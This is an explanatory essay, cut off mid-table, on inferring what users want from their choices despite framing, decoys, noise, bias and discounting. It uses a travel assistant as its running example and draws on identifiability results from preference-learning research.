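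Selective descriptions had the opposite result. In the terms of the disease problem, only 11% took the gamble when the choice was between saving 200 people and a gamble described only as a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the choice was between 400 people dying and a gamble described only as a one-third chance of nobody dying, 82% took it. An assistant inferring a traveller's attitude to risk from past bookings would need information on how the travel site described the flights.

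### Choosing and pricing

People can also reverse their ranking of two options when they price them instead of choosing between them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with pairs of bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likelier prize.

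The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the psychologists' methods. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they ran the experiment with real money and controlled for many alternative explanations, but the reversals persisted. The usual explanation is that people choosing between bets look mainly at the chance of winning, while people setting a price start from the size of the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjust too little for the odds.

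Slovic and others concluded that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. On this view, someone who has to price an unfamiliar bet puts together a value from whatever the question brings to mind, because they have no stored value to look up. The form of the question therefore helps determine the answer.

The level of the prices people state can be somewhat arbitrary even when the differences between those prices make sense. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an unpleasant sound and asked whether they would listen to it again for a small sum, which was higher for some people than for others. They then asked for the lowest payment each person would accept to hear the sound for various lengths of time. People who had considered the higher sum demanded more, but every group demanded more for longer sounds. Later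 studies of anchoring on prices have found that the first number people consider has a smaller effect. If travellers set prices in the same way, an assistant can trust their view of which layover is worse more than the dollar amount they say they would pay to avoid it.

### Other options on the list

A decoy is an option that hardly anyone chooses but that makes another option more attractive. Suppose a site adds a $490 flight with a four-hour layover to the traveller's list. It is worse in both respects than the $465 flight with a two-hour layover, but its layover is shorter than the $420 flight's. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) that adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing the option that beat it outright. The Boltzmann model rules this out by assumption.

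Decoys work less reliably when options aren't presented as tables of numbers, the usual format in laboratory studies. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), found the effect when they described products with numbers, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn made 91 attempts to produce the effect, many with pictures or verbal descriptions, and only 11 produced it reliably. Flight listings are mostly numbers, so a travel assistant has more reason to account for decoys than an assistant that helps people choose a sofa.

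The spread of values on a list can also affect people's answers, but researchers have found effects in both directions. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts were the same for everyone, one paying 2.20 for 9 tasks and the other 2.70 for 12. The other two made either the range of pay or the range of work much wider. Widening the range did not detectably change how people ranked the fixed pair. But when each contract also included two more kinds of task, people gave extra weight to whichever feature varied most. Time pressure had the same effect on the simple contracts.

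An experiment by Jason Somerville, which Bondi and colleagues discuss, found that widening the range of prices made any given price difference seem smaller rather than larger. The average participant was willing to pay about 17% more after the experimenter added an apparently irrelevant option. Showing a traveller a $2,000 first-class fare might make a $45 saving look trivial, or it might make the traveller think mainly about price. An assistant can't apply one standard correction, but it can at least record which options the traveller saw.

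### The same question again

People also change their answers when the wording and the options stay the same. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries and repeated each choice three times with other questions in between. Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question.

Nearly all the changes came on four questions that the experimenters had designed so that neither lottery was clearly better. In one, the first lottery paid $1.90 with a 75% chance and $3.85 otherwise, and the second paid $0.80 or $4.70 with equal chance. Between 39% and 51% of the students were inconsistent on each of these four questions, but almost nobody was when one lottery was clearly better. This is evidence against a strong version of the idea that people construct their preferences, since people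 who made them up entirely on the spot would waver on easy questions too.

The result is also a problem for the Boltzmann model, in which people are inconsistent when two options are close in value. Students were consistent when the options were easy to compare, even if the difference in value was small. In one easy question, the lotteries' average payouts differed by only 2.5 cents, but one lottery paid at least as much as the other whatever happened, and no more than 6% of students were inconsistent. In the hard question above, the average payouts differed by about 36 cents, and at least 39% of students were inconsistent.

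Many of these changes seem to have been intentional rather than noise. In a later part of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva told the students that they would see each question three times in a row, and 71% still gave different answers to the same question. Some paid a small fee to have a computer flip a coin for them. When asked why they had varied their answers, most said they had done so on purpose, typically to spread their risk. But only one decision counted for payment, so they could not spread risk across several payoffs.

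*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), an overview, lists three reasons why people change their answers: their preferences change, they make mistakes, or they want to mix their choices. Agranov and Ortoleva consider all three real. Mixing also occurs in important decisions. A German university admissions system asked applicants to submit several rankings of universities at once, and only one, picked at random, would count. About 14% of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, although they had nothing to gain by it.

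If the traveller's tastes have changed, an assistant should rely on the latest answer. If the traveller is making random mistakes, it should pool all the answers. If the traveller is torn, there may be no single answer to find. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, let people randomize between a sure amount and a lottery, and most did so over wide ranges of amounts. According to their overview, people facing an even chance of $20 or nothing wanted to randomize, on average, for every sure amount from $5.30 to $12. If an assistant asked such a person what the lottery was worth to them, the right answer would be a range.

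Over longer periods, the stability of a person's attitude to risk depends on how researchers measure it. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 different measures and retested some of them six months later. People's descriptions of their own risk-taking were fairly stable. Their choices in laboratory gambles were less stable, and results from one kind of gamble poorly predicted results from another. Asking users how cautious they are may therefore provide better evidence than observing a handful of their choices, though economists have traditionally trusted choices more.

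### Why correcting bias is not enough

Professionals also disagree with one another about the same case, and organisations tend to underestimate how much. A noise audit measures this disagreement by having several professionals judge the same cases independently. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit of insurance underwriters. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same case to differ by around 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the two premiums' average, so if one underwriter asked for $9,500, another might ask for $16,700.

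This audit compared different people, but the same professional's judgements also vary from one occasion to another. When software developers estimated on two days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average. An assistant that serves one user faces mainly this noise within a person, while one that learns from the pooled judgements of many people also faces noise between people.

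Bias and noise contribute to total error in a simple way. If error is measured by squaring each miss and taking the average, then:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the misses. Suppose a traveller's estimate of the time it takes to reach the airport is 7 minutes too high on half of all days and 1 minute too low on the other half. The bias is the average miss, which is 3 minutes. Each miss is 4 minutes away from that average, so the noise is 4 minutes. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, 9 + 16 = 25, which is also the average of the squared misses, 49 and 1.

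An assistant that notices the bias can subtract 3 minutes from every estimate. The estimates are then either 4 minutes too high or 4 minutes too low, so the mean squared error is still 16, or 64% of its original value, even though the bias is gone. To reduce the rest, the assistant would need to average several independent estimates or replace the estimate with something steadier, such as a record of past journeys.

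With preferences, an assistant can measure the noise but not the bias, because it cannot see what the traveller was aiming for.

### Hard questions pull answers towards the middle

One source of error depends on how hard the question is. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) ran 31 experiments with about 8,200 people on decisions such as how much to save, how hard to work and how much to give away. In each experiment, they varied a quantity that should affect the decision, such as the interest rate or the pay per task. After each decision, they measured cognitive uncertainty by asking people how likely it was that their decision was not the best one, given their preferences and what they knew.

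In every experiment, people were at least somewhat unsure about most of their decisions. In 28 of the 30 main experiments, uncertain people responded less to the quantity that mattered, and in the other two there was no significant difference. As cognitive uncertainty rose from 0 to 50%, responsiveness fell by 33% on average. The largest fall was 87%, in an experiment on how many tasks people would do at different rates of pay. Enke and Graeber (2023) had already found in *Cognitive Uncertainty* that answers about risks and forecasts move towards an intermediate value when people are unsure, including when experimenters make the problem more complicated.

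The explanation that Enke and colleagues propose is a form of shrinkage. A person has a default answer, which they would give before looking at the details. Thinking about the details gives them a noisy impression of their best answer, and they combine the two. On average:

answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. It equals σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₐ²), where σₐ² is the variance of the noise in the person's thinking and σ₀² is the variance of the best answers they expect across problems of this kind. When thinking is noisier, λ is smaller and the default counts for more.

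Suppose an assistant asks a traveller how much they would pay to avoid a long layover. On full reflection they would say $80, but they are unsure, and they give their own thinking a weight of 0.6 and a default of $50 a weight of 0.4. They say 0.6 × $80 + 0.4 × $50 = $68. By the same rule, they say $32 for a short layover that they would really pay only $20 to avoid.

| | Really worth | Traveller says | Extra cost of direct flight | Assistant that trusts the answer | Better choice |
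|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long layover | $80 | $68 | $75 | books the layover | direct flight |
| Short layover | $20 | $32 | $25 | books the direct flight | layover |

The assistant errs in opposite directions in the two cases, so adding a fixed amount to the traveller's answers would not correct both errors. It also underestimates how much the traveller cares about the length of a layover, because a real difference of $60 appears as $36. Asking again and averaging the answers would still give 68. If the assistant knew the default and the weight, it could work backwards to 80. Knowing only the default would not be enough, because an answer of 68 also fits a traveller whose best answer is 68 and who has no doubts, or one whose best answer is 95 and whose weight is 0.4.

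Asking the traveller how sure they are would provide some of the missing information. In the eight experiments with a correct answer, people who were less certain made larger mistakes, but the correlation was only 0.31. People's uncertainty also varied a good deal from one decision to the next. When Enke and colleagues used each person's average uncertainty instead of their uncertainty about each decision, the fall in responsiveness was about 9%. An assistant therefore couldn't rely on measuring a user's confidence once and reusing the result.

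There is also disagreement about whether doubt is a good sign of error. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to identify choices that people could improve: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking how confident people are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a similar problem where it is clearly a mistake. In experiments on risky choices, the three methods picked out different choices. A traveller may be unsure which flight to choose because the decision is hard to work out or because the two flights are about equally good, and in the second case there is little to correct.

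Enke and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't explain framing effects. They studied cases in which people respond too little to something relevant, whereas in framing experiments people respond too much to something irrelevant. In an experiment where a rational person would ignore the quantity altogether, uncertainty made no significant difference to people's responses. Their tasks were also simple, usually involving one quantity, and people considered each decision in isolation. Having people compare several cases side by side reduced the problem in some tests but not consistently. An assistant that corrected only for shrinkage would still be misled by a one-sided description or a decoy.

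### Can an error be a good use of limited attention?

Shrinkage distorts individual answers but can be a sensible policy. Suppose the best answers to questions of this kind vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and the traveller's impressions have a variance of 150, which gives the weight of 0.6 used above. Reporting each impression unchanged would give a mean squared error of 150, while shrinking towards 50 reduces it to 90. The traveller does worse on unusual questions, such as the one with a best answer of 80, but better on the far more common ones with best answers near 50.

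Resource rationality, the view that many errors result from good use of limited time, attention and memory, extends this idea to human error in general. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set it out in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They argue that researchers should work out the best way to decide given the limits of a human brain, and then compare people with that standard. Anchoring is one example. If a person starts from a number they have just seen and adjusts it in small steps, each step takes time and improves the estimate less than the last. At some point it is reasonable to stop, even though the estimate is still too close to the starting number.

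Enke's review of recent research, *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (2024), similarly traces many known biases to a few ways of saving mental effort, such as approximating or concentrating on whatever stands out. Enke also warns against treating every departure from the textbook model as such an error, since many reflect real preferences, such as a concern for fairness.

The main criticism of resource rationality is that it is too flexible. Almost any behaviour is optimal for some combination of mental costs and available methods, so a theorist who picks these after seeing the behaviour can explain anything. The theory makes a real prediction only if someone measures the costs separately or changes them. For example, if people think less to save effort, they should think harder when more money is at stake. Enke and colleagues raised the incentives tenfold in five of their experiments,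 and neither people's uncertainty nor their responsiveness changed much. Supporters can reply that the sums were still small, or that extra effort would not have helped with these problems. Both replies are plausible, but they explain the result after the fact, which is what critics object to.

Even where the theory is right, an assistant should not assume that a sensible shortcut led to the answer the user wants. A traveller may be right to spend two minutes on a booking rather than an hour comparing forty flights. But an assistant can compare them in seconds, so saving effort is no longer a reason to settle for the traveller's quick choice.

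## Can behaviour alone separate what a person wants from the errors they make?

An assistant can't correct for a traveller's errors without knowing what the traveller was aiming for, and it can't work that out from their bookings without knowing what errors they make. More bookings alone don't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even unlimited observations of a person's behaviour are compatible with every possible account of what they want. An assistant can still infer preferences from behaviour, but only by adding an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour itself.

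### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores each thing the person might do. The planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour and includes the person's biases, habits and limited foresight. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer has to infer p and R from π.

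This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether even unlimited amounts of the available data could single out one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann separate it from the ordinary problem of having too little data by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy. The observer can then predict everything the person will do, and would learn nothing by watching for longer.

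Even then, the observer cannot rule out a single reward function. Any reward function, even one that values only missed flights, reproduces the person's behaviour exactly when paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. As a result, whatever the assistant does on the person's behalf, some reward function fits everything the assistant has seen and makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

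### Five explanations of a losing chess player

Suppose Ana plays chess online and loses nearly every game. In a typical position, she can take a pawn or guard her queen. She takes the pawn and loses the queen on the next move. Most people would say that she wants to win but looks only one move ahead. At least four other explanations predict the same move:

| Explanation | Reward | How the planner chooses | What would help Ana |
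|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to win but is short-sighted | 1 for winning the game | what looks best one move ahead | a warning about her queen |
| She is perfectly rational and wants exactly the moves she makes | 1 for taking the pawn, 0 for guarding the queen | the highest reward | leaving her alone |
| She is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite | −1 for taking the pawn, 0 for guarding the queen | the lowest reward | getting her to make any other move |
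| She acts without regard to reward | 0 for everything | takes the pawn whatever the reward | nothing |
| She wants to lose but is bad at it | −1 for winning the game | reverses the reward, then picks what looks best one move ahead | losing faster |

The perfectly rational explanation gives a reward of 1 to the move Ana would make in each possible position and 0 to every other move, so by this account she never makes a mistake. The anti-rational explanation negates those rewards and has her always choose the worst move, so every move she makes is a mistake.

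Watching more games would not show which explanation is right. If Ana beats a beginner, she may be short-sighted and the beginner even weaker, or she may be perfectly rational and have wanted to make those particular moves. All five explanations give the same prediction of what she will do next, but an assistant trying to give her what she wants would behave very differently depending on which one it accepted.

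### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible explanation

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't rule out a reward function tailored to every move, even though such a function looks like a long list of special cases.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ana's moves is 10,000 characters long. The tailored reward function can be written as "run that program, and give 1 to the move it makes and 0 to any other", which might add 100 characters. The planner that ignores reward is the same program, paired with a reward of zero. The anti-rational pair needs a couple of extra minus signs. No pair can be much shorter than these, because running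 any planner on its reward function reproduces Ana's moves, and the shortest program that does so is 10,000 characters long. The sensible pair could therefore be only slightly simpler than the absurd ones.

Other measures of simplicity have similar trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Limiting only the length of the reward function doesn't either, since the shortest reward function is one that is always zero. The result also depends on the programming language. A language designed to express the sensible pair in one character would make that pair the simplest, but its designer would have had to identify the pair beforehand.

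Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify how far each act falls short of the person's best, and they argue that the behaviour doesn't contain this information. For a shopper, this information would include why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's choices in 1974, participants differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

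This part of the case is weaker. It shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but it would need to show that the pair is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, which is complicated too. If Ana's brain represents winning and searches for moves that lead to it, the shortest program that plays like her may do the same. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the absurd pairs, which have to contain that program, would be slightly longer. A similar argument could be made against physics, since a "law" that just lists every event also fits all the data, yet few people conclude that physicists cannot find laws.

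However, the objection does little to distinguish someone who wants to win from someone who wants to lose. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few characters, so the two explanations are almost equally simple whether or not the conjecture is true.

### A biased user in a different world

Ana's goal was in doubt, but behaviour can be ambiguous even when an observer knows what someone wants. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who want good outcomes and choose repeatedly between options with unknown success rates. The observer sees their choices but not the outcomes.

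Suppose a traveller flies often and chooses between two airlines. Trips with airline A go well 80% of the time and trips with airline B 40% of the time. The traveller has a fixed distortion. They recognise a good trip as good with probability u = 0.9 and mistake a bad trip for a good one with probability v = 0.3. If μ is an airline's true success rate, it seems to the traveller to succeed at the rate uμ + v(1 − μ):

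| | True success rate | Good trips seen as good | Bad trips seen as good | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Airline B | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.54 |

An unbiased traveller in a world where the airlines' true success rates are 0.78 and 0.54 would make each choice with exactly the same probability as the biased traveller, if both start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. Before the first trip, their beliefs are the same, so they have the same probability of choosing airline A. Whichever airline they choose, they are equally likely to record a good trip, so their beliefs are equally likely to change in any given way. The same reasoning applies to every later trip. An observer who began by thinking it 50% likely that the traveller was biased would therefore still think so after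 a million trips. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, Biechy and colleagues found that trained classifiers did no better than a coin toss.

In this example, the distortion shrinks the gap between the airlines from 40 percentage points to 24, and airline A still looks better. But with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the apparent rates would be 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, so the traveller would come to favour the worse airline. An assistant that saw only the bookings could not tell that anything was wrong.

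The result depends on the observer not knowing the true success rates. When Biechy and colleagues let a simulated observer see outcomes as well as choices, it could tell the two kinds of user apart. A travel assistant with access to punctuality records can therefore make this distinction more easily than an assistant helping someone choose between friends or careers, where there may be no outside record of how things went.

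*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices cannot determine both their rewards and their beliefs without further assumptions. Beliefs are easier to recover when the reward is clear, as with a serving player who presumably wants to win the game. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proved a similar result for people comparing two options with limited attention. A traveller who chooses one flight over another 73% of the time may have a mild preference, a strong preference based on a difference that is hard to notice, or no preference and a habit of picking whichever comes first.

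### The confirmation trap

Some distortions depend on what a person already believes. Biechy and colleagues model confirmation bias this way. The user in their model always recognises a success, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes too.

This can lead to what Biechy and colleagues call a confirmation trap. Each bad trip that the traveller remembers as good makes them more confident in the airline, which makes the next bad trip easier to misremember. They also try other airlines less and less. Biechy and colleagues proved that such a user has some chance of staying with a worse option for ever if they start out thinking it unlikely that any alternative is nearly perfect. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs would eventually choose the best option almost every time.

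In one simulation, users chose between four options with success rates of 50%, 80%, 60% and 30%, and initially preferred the 50% option. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased user got stuck on that option and came to believe that it almost never failed. Measured against always choosing the best option, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices. An assistant that treats choices as preferences would conclude that the users who got stuck wanted the 50% option.

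### Exposing a bias by making choices fail

An observer that can change what happens to the user may be able to expose confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues' test makes the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and stops choosing the option, while a biased user sees most of them as successes and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues proved that if the user is already confident enough in the option, a long enough run of failures makes the chance of misclassifying the user as small as the observer likes.

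The proof guarantees success after 260 failures in the main example, but in simulations, 16 failures were enough to classify about 95% of users correctly if both kinds of user are equally common. In a gentler version, users choose freely and the observer makes the favourite fail only when a user picks it. This took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user faced an average of 9.6 failures, compared with about 16 in the original.

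The same test can be useless for detecting a fixed distortion. Suppose the traveller mistakes one good trip in ten for a bad one but never mistakes a bad trip for a good one, so u = 0.9 and v = 0. The airlines' success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 then appear to be 0.72 and 0.36. This traveller sees every forced failure as a failure, and so does an unbiased traveller whose airlines really have those lower rates, so both react in the same way. Biechy and colleagues proved that no pattern of forced failures can distinguish the two travellers.

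The traveller in the earlier example, with v = 0.3, would see about 5 of 16 forced failures as good trips, while an unbiased traveller would see none, so their behaviour would start to differ. It is still not known how many failures it would take to tell them apart, whether some other test would work better, or whether an observer could detect a belief-dependent bias just by watching. Biechy and colleagues tested their theory on simulated users, and they point out that real people have habits, changing goals and biases that vary in strength.

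Running the test on a real traveller would mean ruining their trips or lying about how the trips went. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Unbiased users would go through this too and gain nothing, and detecting a bias in other users wouldn't cure it. The test could also give the wrong result for someone who stays for a good reason, such as a traveller who knows that the airline's staff are on strike and that the cancellations will soon end.

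Biechy and colleagues recommend limiting such tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented and can check the evidence. Showing a traveller the airline's real punctuality record would meet that standard much more easily than cancelling flights, but their proof doesn't cover showing the record.

### Assumptions about what counts as an error

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their theorem by adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value or what counts as rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

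One candidate assumption is that people's regrets are accurate. If Ana takes a pawn, loses her queen and says she should have looked, an observer who trusts regret can conclude that taking the pawn was a mistake. This rules out the explanation that she wanted exactly the moves she made. But people also regret good decisions that turned out badly, such as a sensible booking that a storm disrupted, so an assistant that trusted every regret would mistake some good decisions for errors.

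Another candidate is a view about what should be irrelevant. In the blog post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong compares three experiments in which something changes the price that people offer for a product. In the first, they hear a random number. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them, and in the third, the insult or compliment will also be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the change in price a bias when the cause is a random number, perfectly rational when it is a public insult, and something in between when the insult is private. The prices could be identical in all three cases, so these judgements differ because of a shared view that random numbers don't matter to people and public humiliation does.

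A commenter on the post applies this to money pumps, like the one that left the stamp collector thirty cents poorer. Someone who enjoys trading in circles is paying for a pastime. Calling them irrational assumes that people don't value the trading itself. That assumption is almost certainly right, but we can't confirm it from the person's choices.

### Shared human judgement

People routinely work out what others want from their behaviour, which the theorem seems to rule out. They watch someone play chess, conclude that the player wants to win, and are usually right. In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong suggests that people can do this because evolution has given them similar ways of interpreting each other. Two observers of Ana's games will therefore reach similar conclusions, and Ana will often agree with them. On this view, people rely on shared normative assumptions without noticing.

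Designers can therefore train an assistant on human judgements about what people want. Armstrong's example is a program that detects clickbait. To train it, programmers collect articles that people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to read. The programmers use their own judgement to decide what other people wouldn't want to read, even if this feels like ordinary technical work.

The method should work well for familiar situations in which most people agree, but it is less reliable across cultures. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character and Indians by the circumstances. Shared judgement may also fail in situations unlike any people have experienced. This matters less for an assistant that books flights, but Armstrong considers it the greater danger for powerful AI systems that could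 change the world in strange ways.

### Limits on thinking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more systematic assumption, resource rationality, under which an observer gives more weight to planners that a person with limited time, memory and attention might sensibly use. They rightly claim only that this assumption "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates how behaviour can help separate wants from errors. When both an orange and a blue star are easy to find in a maze, a person heads for the orange one, but they go to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, though not longer. A limit on how far ahead the person can plan explains both choices. A change in preferences would be a strange explanation, since only the difficulty of the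 search has changed.

Suppose Ana plays better when she has more time, as we would expect if she wants to win. If she wanted to lose, extra thinking would be making her worse at getting what she wants, which no sensible use of limited resources would do. An observer that assumes people use their limited resources sensibly can therefore reject the idea that she wants to lose, which it could not do by favouring simpler explanations.

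It can do so only because it assumes from the start that people's thinking generally serves their goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and regard it as an advantage, because it treats people as rational creatures who make mistakes and gives more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. The assumption is plausible for most people most of the time, but it is still normative.

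It also leaves some ambiguity. If Ana spends five seconds on each move, she may find thinking hard, or she may not care much whether she wins. She would welcome a warning about her queen in the first case, but might find it annoying in the second. To tell which is true, an observer needs to know either how hard she finds thinking or how much she wants to win. Jacob and colleagues avoid the problem in their work on chess by assuming that all the players want to win.

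### Speech and other evidence

An assistant can usually ask Ana what she wants, but her answer helps only if the assistant assumes that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. Speech is formally just more behaviour, so a complete policy includes everything Ana would say. A planner that ignores reward can produce the sentence "I want to win" as easily as it produces a bad move, so the sentence alone can't rule out the strange explanations.

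Evidence about how someone reaches a decision has a similar limitation. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is even stronger, and she decides to call his bet. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and be judging her chances from his confidence. These goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code and see whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" really represented that, and a human brain doesn't have labelled variables. Xing suggests using response times and eye movements to learn how closely people attended to a comparison, but this also requires a theory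 connecting those measurements to attention.

Of all these assumptions, trusting what people say about their goals is probably the most useful to an ordinary assistant. It assumes little, it rules out absurd explanations at once, and the user can correct a misunderstanding. It helps least when words and choices conflict. A traveller may say that layovers don't bother them but pay extra to avoid one on every trip. They may be mistaken about their own preferences, or they may be overpaying out of habit. More bookings of the same kind would not show which, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

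## Which models of an imperfect user recover preferences best?

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how people err, and models differ in how much they assume. In simulations, a model that includes the right kind of bias recovers preferences much better than the Boltzmann model, which treats every error as noise. But a model with the wrong bias can be badly misleading. Researchers have tested few of these methods on real people.

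### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Suppose someone smokes every day but wishes they could quit. An observer who allows only for random errors will conclude that they would rather smoke, since random errors would not produce the same mistake every day. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) develops a method that uses Bayesian inference to consider other explanations. It starts with a probability for each explanation and multiplies it by how likely the observed behaviour would be if that explanation were true. Each explanation specifies what the person values, what they believe, how they discount the future and how noisy their choices are.

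In one of their examples, Alice walks to lunch. She takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and at the last moment she goes into the shop instead. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so a simple taste for doughnuts doesn't explain her route. Suppose an observer considers three explanations, with these made-up probabilities:

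| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of this walk | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the café but gave in to temptation | 20% | 30% | 6% | 39% |
| She prefers doughnuts and didn't know about the nearer branch | 20% | 40% | 8% | 53% |
| She prefers doughnuts, knew about both branches and walked erratically | 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 8% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 15.2%. If the observer then learns that Alice knew about the nearer branch, the explanation based on ignorance is ruled out, and the probability that she prefers the café rises from 39% to 83%. Since learning about her beliefs changes the conclusion about her preferences, it makes sense to estimate the two together.

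### Hyperbolic discounting

To model temptation, Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which value falls quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. An amount A that arrives after a delay D has the present value:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1.5 per day, which is very impatient, a person's preference depends on how far away both payments are:

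| | Smaller, sooner payment | Larger, later payment | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or tomorrow | 10 now: 10 | 20 tomorrow: 20 / 2.5 = 8 | 10 now |
| In 100 or 101 days | 10 in 100 days: 10 / 151 = 0.07 | 20 in 101 days: 20 / 152.5 = 0.13 | 20 in 101 days |

This person plans to wait for the 20 but changes their mind when the 10 is about eight hours away. Exponential discounting, the usual alternative, never produces such a reversal. It reduces value by the same proportion for each day of delay, so postponing both payments equally doesn't change which one is worth more.

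People who discount hyperbolically may or may not foresee that their preferences will reverse. Alice is naive, meaning she expects her future self to share her present priorities. From a distance she prefers the café, and she doesn't foresee wanting doughnuts once she is outside the shop. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who didn't consider temptation might conclude that Beth likes long walks.

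If Alice is naive, her walk also reveals roughly how much she prefers the café. She must value it more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the shop.

### Comparison with human observers

Evans and colleagues compared their program's conclusions with those of human observers. In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking the long way round. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. A model that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts, which the person chose more often. The human result is weak support for the program, because its margin of error was 7 percentage points and people may have been evenly split.

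The explanations people gave are better evidence. When 120 participants knew that the walker was well informed and usually went to the café, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for routes like Alice's and Beth's. Another 71 participants, who knew neither of these things and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The three explanations they mentioned most often were also the three that the program scored highest.

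Agreement with human observers doesn't prove that the program is right, because people may share a mistaken theory of one another. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard.

### When a known bias still hides the preference

Even an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts the future may be unable to work out what they value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a person who buys a gym membership and then doesn't go. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. If a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the time of purchase. Once the person is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so a naive person, who doesn't foresee this change, buys the membership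 and stays at home.

Someone with quite different values could behave in the same way. Suppose another person simply likes being a member and gets little from exercise:

| | Wants to get fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Later benefits | +30 | +1 |
| Best plan at the time of purchase | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |
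| Exercising, without discounting | +14 | −0.5 |

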